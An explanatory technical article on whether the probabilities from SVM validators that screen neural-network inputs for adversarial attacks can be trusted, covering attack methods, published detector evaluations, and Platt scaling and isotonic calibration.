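# Can the confidence of an SVM that screens for adversarial inputs be trusted?

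## What the validator does and what its confidence claims

A validator is a small classifier that screens inputs to a neural network, called the protected model, and labels each one clean or adversarial before anyone uses the model's answer. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make the protected model err or waste computation. The validator is often a support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier that separates two groups of examples with a single boundary. The SVM gives each input a number, which engineers can convert into a probability, so an input might be labeled adversarial with a probability of 0.98. That probability can be badly wrong even when the software works as designed.

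### What an attacker can do to the protected model

The protected model is a long chain of arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Training on labelled examples adjusts those numbers until the model labels most pictures of cats "cat". Training does not guarantee a sensible output for a picture that differs very slightly from a familiar one, and attackers exploit this. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversarial example as a valid input plus a small, imperceptible perturbation designed to make the network misclassify it.

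Other attacks aim to increase computation rather than change the label. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks on integrity, which aim at wrong answers, from attacks on availability, which increase the time or energy an answer takes. Availability attacks work because many networks use more computation on some inputs than on others. *DeepPerform* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studied adaptive networks, which skip layers or stop early when an intermediate result meets a preset criterion, so simple pictures take less computation than complicated ones. A small perturbation can make a simple picture take much more. In the paper's illustration, the energy for one image rises from 30 to 68 joules, although the image looks the same. The paper also tested five adaptive networks on a phone whose battery lasted for 10,000 ordinary pictures.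 With randomly perturbed pictures, the battery ran out after 3,576 to 6,332, depending on the network.

Attacks that aim to increase a model's energy use or delay complicate the validator's job, because the protected model can answer correctly even when the input is adversarial. Gu and colleagues point out that a monitor that tracks only answer quality may miss such an attack altogether. The validator also has to finish before the protected model does, since otherwise the attack will already have used up the extra energy or time. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) recommends a blunter remedy, a cutoff that ends processing once energy or delay passes a limit. A cutoff needs no classifier, but Gu and colleagues warn that capping work reduces usefulness and fairness.

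### A check borrowed from ordinary software

Programmers were rejecting bad inputs long before neural networks became a concern. Mozilla's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, gives the example of a field that should hold a number between 0 and 10. The check can be an allowlist, which accepts the permitted values and refuses the rest, or a denylist, which refuses the forbidden values and accepts the rest. For a range of numbers, both give the same result. They differ on inputs the programmer did not foresee, which an allowlist refuses and a denylist accepts. MITRE's *CWE-20*, the entry on improper input validation in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends accepting known good inputs because a search for bad ones will probably miss at least one, especially if the code's environment changes.

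Nobody can write a range check for "a normal photograph of a traffic sign", so for neural networks the rule has to come from data. In *Data Sanity Check for Deep Learning Systems via Learnt Assertions*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2019) insert small auxiliary networks between the layers of the protected model. Each is trained to reproduce the internal values that valid inputs produce, and an input counts as invalid if the reproduction error exceeds a threshold. Thresholds of two to four times the average error on the training data worked well. When the researchers mixed handwritten digits into the inputs of a clothing classifier, one version caught 99% of the digits and wrongly rejected under 2% of the clothes. This is easier than detecting adversarial inputs, because nobody had disguised the digits.

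To detect adversarial inputs, Liu and colleagues estimate how much an input can be altered before the network's label changes. Adversarial inputs tend to need only a small alteration. On a digit-recognition network, a single threshold on this estimate rejected every input from two strong attacks, along with 3% of the valid inputs. On a less accurate network for small colour photographs, the same measure could hardly distinguish inputs from a simpler attack from valid ones.

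Both methods partly resemble an allowlist, since neither needs to see an attack in advance. The usual kind of SVM validator does need attack examples, because it learns to separate clean inputs from adversarial inputs that its builders made with particular attacks. It is not quite a denylist, though, because it labels every possible input as clean or adversarial, including kinds of input that were in neither training group. It has no label for inputs unlike anything in its training set.

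### How an SVM draws its boundary

An SVM works on features, which are numbers that describe an input. *FeatureLens* (2025) computes 51 of them from each image for its small classifiers, while Chen and colleagues give their SVM the output of the protected model's first layer. An example with only two features can be drawn on paper. Suppose the first measures fine-grained noise and the second measures the sharpness of edges, so each training image is a dot. The clean dots lie at the lower left and the adversarial dots at the upper right. The clean dot nearest the adversarial group is at (2, 2), and the nearest adversarial dot is at (3, 3). The two features add up to less than 4 for every other clean dot and more than 6 for every other adversarial dot.

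Many straight lines would separate these two groups. Training picks the line with the widest empty strip on both sides, which here is the line where the two features add up to 5. The margin is the distance from this line to the nearest dot, about 0.7 here. The dots at that distance, (2, 2) and (3, 3), are the support vectors. They alone determine the line, so removing any dot farther away and retraining would not move it.

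Real collections overlap, so no line separates them completely. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) describe the standard remedy, the soft margin, in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. It allows dots inside the strip or on the wrong side of the line, but gives each one a penalty that grows the further it intrudes. The SVM then balances a wide strip against a low total penalty.

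The score of an input x is

f(x) = w·φ(x) + b

where training supplies w, a list of weights that fixes the direction of the boundary, and b, a constant that shifts it. The function φ re-describes the input, and for a straight line it changes nothing, so φ(x) = x. In the example w is (1, 1) and b is −5, which means that the score is simply the sum of the two features minus 5. A dot at (4, 3) scores +2, and a positive score means adversarial. A dot at (1, 2) scores −2 and gets the label clean. The support vectors score +1 and −1.

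A dot at (40, 30) scores +65, far above the score of any training example, although no training example lies near it. The score measures distance from the line (in units that depend on w) and has no upper limit. It is not a probability, and a large score does not mean that the training set contained many similar inputs.

Sometimes the clean dots form a cluster and the adversarial dots surround it, and then no straight line helps. This is where φ earns its place. Give each dot a third coordinate, its squared distance from the centre of the cluster, and the surrounding dots rise above the clean ones, so that a flat sheet fits between them. Training never needs φ itself, only the products φ(x)·φ(z) for pairs of inputs, and a kernel is a function that computes those products directly. The linear kernel is the plain product x·z and gives a flat boundary. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel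 is exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), a measure of similarity that equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed that γ sets. With it the score becomes

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ, yᵢ is +1 for an adversarial one and −1 for a clean one, and αᵢ is a weight from training that equals zero for every input beyond the margin. Such a boundary can curve around a cluster. It also treats the stray dot at (40, 30) quite differently. The dot resembles no training input, every term in the sum all but vanishes, and what remains is b. The label then depends on the sign of a constant that has nothing to do with the input.

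Which kernel works better has to be found by testing. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) tried several in a detector of attacks on AI tools and found that the linear kernel worked best on text, which has very many features. *AlignTree* (2025), a defence against prompts that try to draw harmful answers from a language model, uses RBF kernels on the model's internal activations to pick up signals that a flat boundary would miss.

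### Two numbers with the same name

The protected model and the validator can each output a number between 0 and 1, and the literature calls both numbers confidence. If someone alters a photograph of a stop sign, the protected model might output "speed limit, 0.99" and the validator "adversarial, 0.97". The protected model's confidence is about what the sign says, which it gets wrong, while the validator's is about whether someone tampered with the photograph, which it gets right. After a cost attack, the protected model might well output "stop sign, 0.99", which is correct, and the validator's label "adversarial" would still be correct.

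The validator's confidence is easy to confuse with the protected model's because some validators use the protected model's confidence as input. *DISSECTOR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) tracks it through successive stages of the computation, on the idea that it should grow steadily for inputs the model can handle. The best-known complaints about confidence also concern the protected model. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) excludes methods based on softmax, the usual formula for turning a network's outputs into probabilities, because earlier studies had shown those probabilities to be unreliable. That finding does not carry over to an SVM, whose probabilities come from a different procedure that can fail in different ways.

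Unless stated otherwise, "confidence" means the probability that the validator assigns to the label it chose. If it assigns a probability of 0.03 to "adversarial", it labels the input "clean" with a confidence of 0.97.

### What 0.98 asserts

Suppose a validator flags 100 inputs as adversarial, each with confidence 0.98. An analyst examines them and finds that 50 are adversarial and 50 are clean. Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so a calibrated validator would have been right about 98 times. This validator is overconfident, meaning that its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, here by 48 percentage points. A single input could not have revealed the problem, because even a calibrated validator is wrong about 2% of the time when its confidence is 0.98.

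Whether the 50 mistakes mean that detection has failed depends on how many of the inputs were adversarial. If the 100 flags came from 1,000 inputs of which 50 were adversarial, the validator caught every attack and wrongly flagged 50 of the 950 clean inputs. A flag then raises the chance that an input is adversarial from one in twenty to one in two. If half of the inputs were adversarial, a flag carries no information, because about half of any 100 inputs picked at random would be adversarial too. The validator is overconfident by 48 points in both cases.

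A confidence of 0.98 probably comes from an honest count on labelled examples that the builders collected beforehand. Biggio and colleagues point out that learning algorithms like SVMs assume stationarity, meaning that the training data and the data in operation come from the same distribution. The count stays valid only under this condition, which an adversary has every reason to break. Pinconschi and colleagues note a similar restriction for runtime monitors of neural networks, which apply mainly to inputs that follow the distribution of the training data. The operator sees only the figure 0.98, which means that among inputs like those in the builders' sample, mixed in the same proportions, about 98 in 100 with this score were adversarial.

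### Who acts on the number

Automatic blocking makes the least use of the confidence. Chen and colleagues' validator stops the computation whenever the SVM detects a resource-hungry input, which requires only the sign of the score. An operator who worries about turning away honest users may block only when the confidence is above 0.95. Overconfidence defeats this precaution, since the 50 false alarms in the example are above 0.95, as are the 50 real attacks.

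Other software may also use the confidence score. *AlignTree* passes the confidence scores of many SVMs to a final classifier as features. That classifier can learn to discount a score that is always too high, if the error is the same after deployment as in training.

Overconfidence causes a different problem when people review the validator's decisions. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes a simple form of triage, in which an image is flagged or removed from the dataset if its detector value exceeds a threshold. A fuller version would block the confident cases automatically and send the doubtful ones, such as those between 0.5 and 0.9, to a person. An overconfident validator would send that person too few cases. In the example, all 50 clean inputs have a confidence of 0.98, so the reviewer never sees any of them.

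A threshold chosen to minimize expected loss depends most heavily on the reported confidence, because it uses it directly as a probability in a calculation. If blocking a clean input loses 9 units and missing an adversarial one loses 1, then blocking an input that is adversarial with probability p has an expected loss of 9(1 − p), and letting it through has an expected loss of p. Blocking is therefore better when p exceeds 0.9. If 100 inputs each get a confidence of 0.98, the operator blocks them all, expecting to lose 18 units on two clean inputs instead of 98 units on missed attacks. If 50 of the inputs are actually clean, blocking them all loses 450 units, while letting them all through would have lost 50.

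## How SVM validators are built and tested

People who build an SVM validator generate most of the data used to train and test it. They attack their own protected model to obtain adversarial inputs, train the SVM on some of the results and test it on the rest. In a simple case, Chen and colleagues built a detector for images that make a model do extra work. They altered 1,000 images to have this effect, ran the originals and the altered versions through the protected model's first layer, and trained a linear SVM to tell the two groups apart. They then tested it on another 1,000 images and their altered versions. Other SVM validators follow the same pattern, with different choices at each step.

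### Making the attacks

Most attacks on image classifiers start from the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, how fast the model's error grows as that pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in the direction of greater error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J measures the model's error on image x with true label y, and ∇ₓJ is the gradient. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel, so the pixels all move by the same small amount ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, a pixel at 0.50 becomes 0.51 or 0.49. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) repeat smaller steps of this kind while keeping the total change within a limit. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) search for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the image, and DeepFool stops as soon as the predicted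 label changes.

Chen and colleagues wanted to increase computation, so they used a different attack. They trained a second neural network, the generator, to take an image and output a small perturbation that activates as many parts of the protected model as possible. The generator is also trained to fool a third network, the discriminator, which is trained to tell altered images from originals.

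Some attacks fail to fool the network, and the builders of a validator have to decide what to do with them. Gorbett and Blanchard, in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, kept only altered images that the network got wrong. Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, increased the distortion of each image until the network made a mistake. If it never did, they added the unaltered image to the collection as a clean one. Neither collection therefore includes failed attacks, although a validator in operation would meet them.

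### Scores, thresholds and the test

After training, the SVM scores images that were not in its training set. For example, three adversarial images might score 2.1, 0.8 and −0.3, and three clean ones 0.5, −0.4 and −1.5. If the SVM flags scores above zero as adversarial, it labels four of the six images correctly. Lowering the threshold to −0.35 would catch the third adversarial image without adding a false alarm, so the SVM would label five correctly. But choosing −0.35 by looking at these six images fits the threshold to the test set, so the builder should use separate validation examples to choose it.

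Many papers avoid the choice by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means every adversarial input scores above every clean one. The six images above form nine adversarial–clean pairs, and the adversarial image scores higher in eight, so the AUROC is 0.89.

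An SVM with a high AUROC may still have to flag many good inputs to catch most of the bad ones. Gorbett and Blanchard's SVM reached an AUROC of 0.941 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but it had to flag 27.7% of the good inputs to catch 95% of the bad ones.

### What the SVM receives

The designs differ most in their features, which also determine how much of the protected model has to run before the validator can classify an input. The best-known designs are SafetyNet, from 2017, and a detector based on image frequencies, from 2023. Builders still use the approach, for example in AlignTree, which defends language models.

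*Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that computes its features from the image alone, without using any part of the protected model. It decomposes the image into patterns that range from slow changes of brightness (low frequency) to variation from one pixel to the next (high frequency). Natural photographs concentrate their energy in the low frequencies. Perturbations very likely have a different distribution, because the usual attack formulas don't control how their energy is spread across frequencies. The patterns are built from Krawtchouk polynomials, whose settings determine both how fine a pattern is and which part of the image it emphasizes. The detector adds up the coefficients in each frequency band and passes the sums to the SVM. A secret key selects the settings, which makes it harder for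 an attacker to work out which features to avoid.

Accuracy depended heavily on the images. In one series of tests it was 99.99% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 96.55% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 90.95% on ImageNet. Varied image content interferes with the traces of an attack. Accuracy also depended on the protected model and the attack, ranging from 81.19% to 99.03% across five networks and three attacks on ImageNet.

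Chen and colleagues trained an SVM on only the output of the network's first layer. They tested it on five combinations of network and dataset. For each, they ran one test that limited the perturbation's overall size and another that limited the largest change to any one pixel. Eight of the ten AUROCs lie between 0.922 and 1.

The other two, 0.586 and 0.377, are for a network called DeepShallow on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. According to the paper's text, however, every result for the first kind of limit exceeds 0.99. An AUROC of 0.377 is worse than guessing, because clean images usually scored higher than adversarial ones. DeepShallow reached 1.0 under both limits on photographs of house numbers, so the network's design cannot fully explain the low values.

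The near-perfect results are also a little surprising, because the generator had learned to make its alterations hard to tell from the originals. It probably leaves a consistent trace in the first layer that a linear boundary can detect. If so, the test measures how well the SVM detects this particular generator's alterations.

In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) hypothesized that adversarial inputs produce unusual patterns of activation late in the network. They replaced each activation in a late layer with one of two or four levels, depending on which thresholds it exceeded, and an RBF SVM compared the resulting code with codes from training. They made the levels coarse to hinder attackers who follow the gradient. These attackers need small changes in the image to produce small changes in the detector's score, but a quantized value stays constant until it jumps.

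Lu and colleagues tested SafetyNet on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against FGSM, two iterative attacks and DeepFool, and plotted the detection results as curves. They reported percentages for their own application, in which the protected model decides whether a photograph and its depth map show a real scene. An SVM on one late layer of that model flagged 89% of the adversarial inputs made from fake scenes and 81% of those made from real ones. It also flagged 17% of the unaltered fake scenes and 12% of the unaltered real ones.

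Gorbett and Blanchard gave their SVM the network's last hidden layer and its output probabilities, sorted by size, which total 2,058 numbers per image for CIFAR-10. They found that a linear kernel generalized better than other kernels. Their SVM has a broader task than a validator. It separates inputs the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, whether through an attack, image damage such as blur, an unfamiliar kind of object or an ordinary mistake. A cost attack that leaves the answer correct would not count as a bad input.

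For all four kinds of error together, the AUROC was 0.969 on CIFAR-10, 0.931 on Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version with 200 classes) and 0.941 on ImageNet. The paper's headline figures for the first two datasets, 0.973 and 0.957, come from networks that were also trained on unfamiliar images. An SVM trained and tested on the PGD attack alone scored above 0.99 on all three datasets, but the AUROC for one version of the C&W attack was below 0.9 on Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet.

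**Several layers and several detectors.** Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, built an ensemble called ENAD around a one-class SVM. This type of SVM learns the outline of a single group and scores new inputs by how well they fit. Here the group consists of the protected model's own training images. ENAD adds two other measures: the distance to the average image of a class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary (the Mahalanobis distance), and an estimate based on the distances to the nearest clean neighbours. Computing all three at four layers gives twelve scores, s₁ to s₁₂. Logistic regression combines them into the probability that an input is adversarial:

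p = 1 / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁s₁ + … + β₁₂s₁₂))

ENAD classifies an input as adversarial when p exceeds 0.5. It learns the weights β from labelled examples, so the ensemble needs adversarial examples for training even though its one-class SVMs fit their boundaries without them.

Craighero and colleagues tested ENAD on two networks and three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers), using four attacks (FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and C&W). Across these 24 settings, its AUROC ranged from 0.831 to 0.9999, and in 22 of them it matched or beat each of its three component detectors. ENAD takes roughly as much computing time as the three detectors combined.

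Monteiro and colleagues trained two networks of different design for the same task and gave an RBF SVM the output probabilities of both. An attack affects each network differently, so disagreement between them suggests an attack. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the SVM was 91% to 93% accurate against four gradient-based attacks. It was 93% to 98% accurate against blur and two kinds of random noise, each just strong enough to change the predicted label.

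The AUROC equals the accuracy to two decimals in all fourteen of these results. Computing the AUROC from the final labels instead of the scores produces this match on a balanced set. If that is the reason, the figures don't measure how well the scores rank inputs on the same side of the threshold.

### Attacks that barely change the answer

Because DeepFool stops once the label flips, the protected model usually gives its wrong answer with low confidence. Lu and colleagues found such inputs harder to detect than ones the model misclassified with high confidence. Further attack steps raise the model's confidence in the wrong label, but they also make the activations more abnormal, which makes the input easier for the SVM to detect.

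Later results mostly agree. ENAD's AUROC was lowest on DeepFool in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. With one network on CIFAR-100, it was 0.831 on DeepFool and 0.999 on FGSM. Wang and colleagues trained a single SVM on fifteen attacks against a digit classifier, using only 333 adversarial images from each attack. Its accuracy was close to 100% on most attacks and lowest on DeepFool, at about 87%.

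Lu and colleagues also ran attacks designed to fool the network and the SVM together. On CIFAR-10, between 7% and 22% of the resulting inputs fooled both, depending on the attack. The protected model's average confidence on inputs from these attacks was 69% to 75%, compared with 95% on unaltered images. Evading the SVM apparently lowered the model's confidence, so Lu and colleagues also proposed rejecting low-confidence answers.

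Gorbett and Blanchard found an exception when their SVM for detecting all kinds of error failed on PGD inputs, which the network classified with an average confidence of nearly 100%. Its average confidence on correctly classified images was only 80% for ImageNet and 86% for Tiny ImageNet. Confidence was lower on the other kinds of error than on PGD, so the SVM had probably learned to treat low confidence as a sign of error. Yet an SVM trained only on PGD inputs detected them almost perfectly. A confidently wrong answer may produce a stronger signal, but an SVM can use it only if its training data links that signal to error.

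### What the usual test leaves out

The main results in all six papers come from training and testing on the same attack methods. All the papers except the one by Chen and colleagues also tested attacks that were absent from training, and the drop in performance ranged from almost none to large. Even when the attack is the same, its settings affect how hard it is to detect. Monteiro and colleagues looked for the weakest distortion that would fool the network on each image, which makes detection harder than a fixed, generous limit would.

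The clean examples are usually untouched images, so an SVM can do well by detecting any alteration, even a harmless one. Craighero and colleagues guarded against this by adding images with random noise to the clean group if the network still classified them correctly. Wang and colleagues did something similar in a separate experiment with noise and compression. Their accuracy on ImageNet was then between 87.6% and 93.7%, close to the 90.95% with untouched images. Monteiro and colleagues, by contrast, labelled noisy images as attacks if the noise changed the answer, so the papers do not agree on when a noisy image counts as clean.

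The share of adversarial inputs and the treatment of paired images also differ. The table shows what the main text of each paper reports.

| Paper | Adversarial share of test | Clean and attacked versions of the same image | Both versions on the same side of the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | half | yes | yes |
| Lu and colleagues | not stated for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | not stated | not stated |
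| Monteiro and colleagues | about half | no, each image appears once | does not arise |
| Wang and colleagues | half | yes | yes with fifteen attacks, otherwise not stated |
| Gorbett and Blanchard | half, counting all kinds of error | not stated | not stated |
| Craighero and colleagues | one third | yes, plus a noisy version | not stated |

An even mix of clean and adversarial inputs is convenient because guessing scores 50%, but few operators would expect half of their inputs to be attacks. Pairing is useful because the same pictures appear in both groups, so the SVM cannot succeed by learning which ones the attacker chose.

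If one version of a picture is used for training and the other for testing, the two sets are no longer independent. Gorbett and Blanchard state that their training and test data are disjoint, which rules out the same file being in both sets, but not necessarily two versions of one photograph. Such overlap could make the measured accuracy too high or too low, and the published descriptions don't give enough detail to tell which. It could be too low because, with an RBF kernel, the training example most similar to an attacked test image may be its own clean version, which pulls the score towards the wrong label, "clean".

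None of the six papers reports a calibration measure in its main text. In most of them, the SVM outputs a score or a label that the researchers never converted into a probability, so the question of calibration hardly arose. ENAD does output a probability, but Craighero and colleagues evaluated it with measures such as the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the inputs and would not change if every probability were halved. It is therefore unknown whether nine in ten of the inputs with a probability of 0.9 were adversarial.

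## How an SVM score becomes a probability

A trained SVM gives each input a score, and a separate step converts the score into a probability. The usual method is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of labelled examples. The score is the curve's only input, so an unfamiliar image gets the same confidence as a familiar one if their scores are the same.

### Why the score is not a probability

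The penalty that a soft-margin SVM gives each training example is called the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

Here y is +1 for an adversarial example and −1 for a clean one. An adversarial example that scores +1 or more has no penalty, however high the score. At +0.4 its penalty is 0.6, and at −2 it is 3. The same rule applies to clean examples with the signs reversed. According to *Support Vector Machines*, a guide from the Python library scikit-learn, training minimizes the sum of these penalties multiplied by a constant C, plus half the squared length of w. The second term keeps the margin wide.

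This penalty does not train the score to reflect how often a label is correct. Suppose 100 training examples have identical features, and so must all get the same score, and 70 of them are adversarial. A score of +1 gives a total penalty of 60, because each of the 30 clean examples adds 2. A score of 0 would give 100 and a score of +2 would give 90, so +1 gives the lowest total if we leave the margin term aside. If 95 of the 100 were adversarial, +1 would still give the lowest total, so nobody could recover the 70% or the 95% from the score.

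One can still try to read the hinge loss as a probability by treating a large penalty as a sign that the label was improbable. Sollich's *Probabilistic Methods for Support Vector Machines* gives each label the probability exp(−C × loss) / (1 + exp(−2C)). The two probabilities then add up to less than 1 at every score except +1 and −1. With C = 1, an input on the boundary gets 0.32 for "clean" and 0.32 for "adversarial", which leaves about a third of the probability unassigned.

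Rescaling SVM scores to fit between 0 and 1 doesn't work well. Dietterich's *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* reviews comparisons in which uncalibrated SVM values cluster near 0.5, making them too cautious about clear cases. SVMs are therefore not inherently overconfident. Their confidence depends on the curve fitted to the scores and on whether later inputs resemble the ones used to fit it.

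### Platt's curve

Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, left the SVM as it was and added a curve with two adjustable numbers:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B))

Here f is the score and p is the probability that the input is adversarial. A sets the curve's steepness and is negative if higher scores indicate an adversarial input, while B shifts the curve left or right. The main alternative at the time was to train a kernel classifier to output probabilities directly. Platt objected that such a classifier, unlike an SVM, does not depend on only a few support vectors. On three datasets, the SVM with the added curve gave probabilities about as good as those from the directly trained classifier.

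The S shape follows from how the scores seemed to be distributed. Platt found that the density of scores within each class looked exponential. Suppose that each extra unit of score makes adversarial inputs twice as common and clean inputs half as common. The ratio of adversarial to clean then quadruples with each unit. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is adversarial equal the ratio of the two densities times the ratio of the two group sizes, so the odds quadruple as well. In general,

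log(p / (1 − p)) = −A·f − B

which is the same curve written differently. B includes the mix of clean and adversarial inputs in the data used for fitting. The formula also multiplies the odds by the same factor for every extra unit of score, however high the score already is.

Earlier methods fitted a bell curve to the scores of each class. If the two bell curves have different widths, the probability can rise with the score and then fall. Platt regarded this as a flaw and used a curve that only rises. Such a curve is sensible for typical scores, but it also gives implausibly high scores the highest probabilities.

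To find A and B, one minimizes

F = −Σ [tᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

where the sum runs over the labelled examples and tᵢ is the target for example i. If the targets were 1 for adversarial and 0 for clean, this would be ordinary maximum likelihood: the best A and B would be those that make the observed labels most probable. Platt used slightly softer targets:

- (N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for each of the N₊ adversarial examples
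- 1 / (N₋ + 2) for each of the N₋ clean examples

This is equivalent to adding two imaginary examples to each group, one with each label, and then estimating the group's frequency. It keeps the targets away from 0 and 1, and its effect shrinks as the groups grow.

Lin, Lin and Weng proved in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* that F is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. They also found that Platt's published pseudocode used one example's target for all of them when checking whether a step had improved the fit. Even with that bug fixed, the code produced an average of 589 overflow errors per fit on one dataset and ended with a slightly worse F, 158.62 compared with 157.83. LIBSVM, the library behind scikit-learn's SVM, has included their corrected procedure since version 2.6. So even an overconfident validator today probably has the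 best curve of this shape for the data its builders used.

### A steep curve from easy data

Suppose the builders of a validator set aside 100 clean inputs, which all score −2, and 100 adversarial inputs, which all score +2. The targets are 101/102 = 0.990 for the adversarial inputs and 1/102 = 0.010 for the clean ones.

At the minimum of F, both of its derivatives are zero:

Σ (tᵢ − pᵢ) = 0 and Σ fᵢ(tᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

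With only two different scores, both conditions hold only if p equals the target at each score. At +2 the odds must therefore be 101 to 1, and the logarithm of 101 is 4.62. At −2 it must be −4.62. A line through these two values has a slope of 2.31 and passes through zero, so A = −2.31, B = 0 and

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2.31 f))

| Score | Probability of "adversarial" | Held-out inputs with this score |
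|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.010 | 100 |
| 0 | 0.50 | none |
| +1 | 0.91 | none |
| +2 | 0.990 | 100 |
| +4 | 0.9999 | none |

Only two rows rest on any inputs. The others come from the assumed shape of the curve.

The curve is steep because the two groups were easy to separate. If ten inputs in each group had been on the wrong side, the slope would have been 1.06 and the probability at +2 would have been 0.89. When the groups separate perfectly, the slope also depends on the number of inputs. Ten per group would give a slope of 1.20 and a probability of 0.917 at +2, while 1,000 per group would give 3.45 and 0.999. Without the softer targets, perfectly separated groups would have no best slope, because a steeper curve would always fit better.

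For inputs like the ones set aside, a thousand adversarial inputs without a mistake justify more confidence than ten. But generating another thousand with the same attack makes the curve steeper for every future input, including ones that this attack would never produce.

### Why the scores must be held out

The example used inputs that the SVM had not seen in training. Where possible, training pushes the scores of positive training examples to +1 or higher and those of negative ones to −1 or lower, and many support vectors end up at exactly +1 or −1. Platt noted that the scores of new inputs are unlikely to follow this pattern.

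Suppose an SVM scores all 100 of its adversarial training examples at +1 and all 100 clean ones at −1. It also scores every new input at +1 or −1, but gets one in five wrong. A curve fitted to the training scores has a slope of 4.62 and gives a new input scored at +1 a 0.990 probability of being adversarial. A curve fitted to the scores of 100 new inputs of each kind has a slope of 1.35 and gives a probability of 0.79, close to the true 0.80.

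Platt suggested withholding 30% of the examples from the SVM and using them to fit the curve. If examples are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. The builder splits the data into three parts, trains an SVM on two, scores the third, and repeats this until every example has a score from an SVM that did not train on it. The builder then fits the curve to all these scores. One could also leave out a single example at a time, but that requires training a separate SVM for each example.

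As in testing, the clean and attacked versions of a photograph should stay in the same part of the split. Even a careful split corrects only for the SVM's fit to its own training examples. It can't correct for differences between attacks if a single attack produced all the adversarial inputs, including the held-out ones.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises, not that it follows an S-shaped curve. Among all functions that meet this condition, it selects the one with the smallest average squared difference from the labels, which are 1 for adversarial inputs and 0 for clean ones.

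The standard algorithm, pool adjacent violators, is simple enough to do by hand. In order of score, the six images from the earlier threshold example have labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The third and fourth labels are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 0.5. The result, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, never falls, so the algorithm stops. With more data, it may have to merge larger groups several times.

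This freedom requires more examples. From two comparisons, Dietterich roughly estimates that Platt scaling needs about 500 examples and isotonic regression between 4,000 and 8,000. By this estimate, a set of 2,000 images, the size of Chen and colleagues' training set, would be enough for Platt scaling but not for isotonic regression. Wikipedia's *Platt scaling* reports that isotonic regression works better when enough data is available, citing a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana. Dietterich reads the same study as showing that Platt's curve already fits well for SVMs.

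Isotonic regression would give even more extreme probabilities than Platt scaling on the 200 easy inputs. All the clean inputs score below all the adversarial ones, so the method doesn't merge any clean scores with adversarial ones, and a score of +2 gets a probability of exactly 1. Implementations usually give all higher scores the same probability.

### When the label and the probability disagree

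The sign of the score determines the SVM's label, but the fitted curve need not pass through 0.5 at a score of zero. It reaches 0.5 where A·f + B = 0, or f = −B/A. If A = −2 and B = 1, that score is 0.5, so an input with a score of 0.3 is labeled "adversarial" even though its estimated probability of being adversarial is only 0.40.

This can happen in scikit-learn, a widely used library. *SVC*, the reference page for its standard SVM classifier, warns that the probabilities may be inconsistent with the labels and are meaningless on very small datasets. If the user requests probabilities, the library fits Platt's curve to scores from five-fold cross-validation. The curve's parameters, A and B, therefore come from SVMs that each trained on four fifths of the data, while the label comes from a final SVM trained on all of it. The library's guide recommends using the raw scores if probabilities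 aren't needed.

scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), the release notes from June, deprecates this built-in option and schedules its removal for version 1.11. The reason has nothing to do with calibration: the option is not safe to use when several threads run at once. The notes point users to a separate tool, which scikit-learn's *CalibratedClassifierCV* describes. It offers Platt's sigmoid by default, with isotonic regression and temperature scaling as alternatives. In the recommended setting, it uses cross-validation to get the held-out scores and then trains one SVM on all the data, much as before. This tool chooses the label with the higher calibrated probability, so its labels and probabilities agree, but its labels can differ from the sign of the SVM's score.

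The choice of threshold can greatly affect accuracy. In an example from Dietterich, a linear SVM's accuracy rose from 64% to 79% after calibration. Platt's curve keeps all the scores in the same order, and isotonic regression never reverses two of them, so the improvement almost certainly came from moving the threshold. Dietterich gives the same explanation for accuracy gains in another experiment, with other classifiers. In Platt's own experiments, the threshold came out at a score of −0.17 instead of 0.

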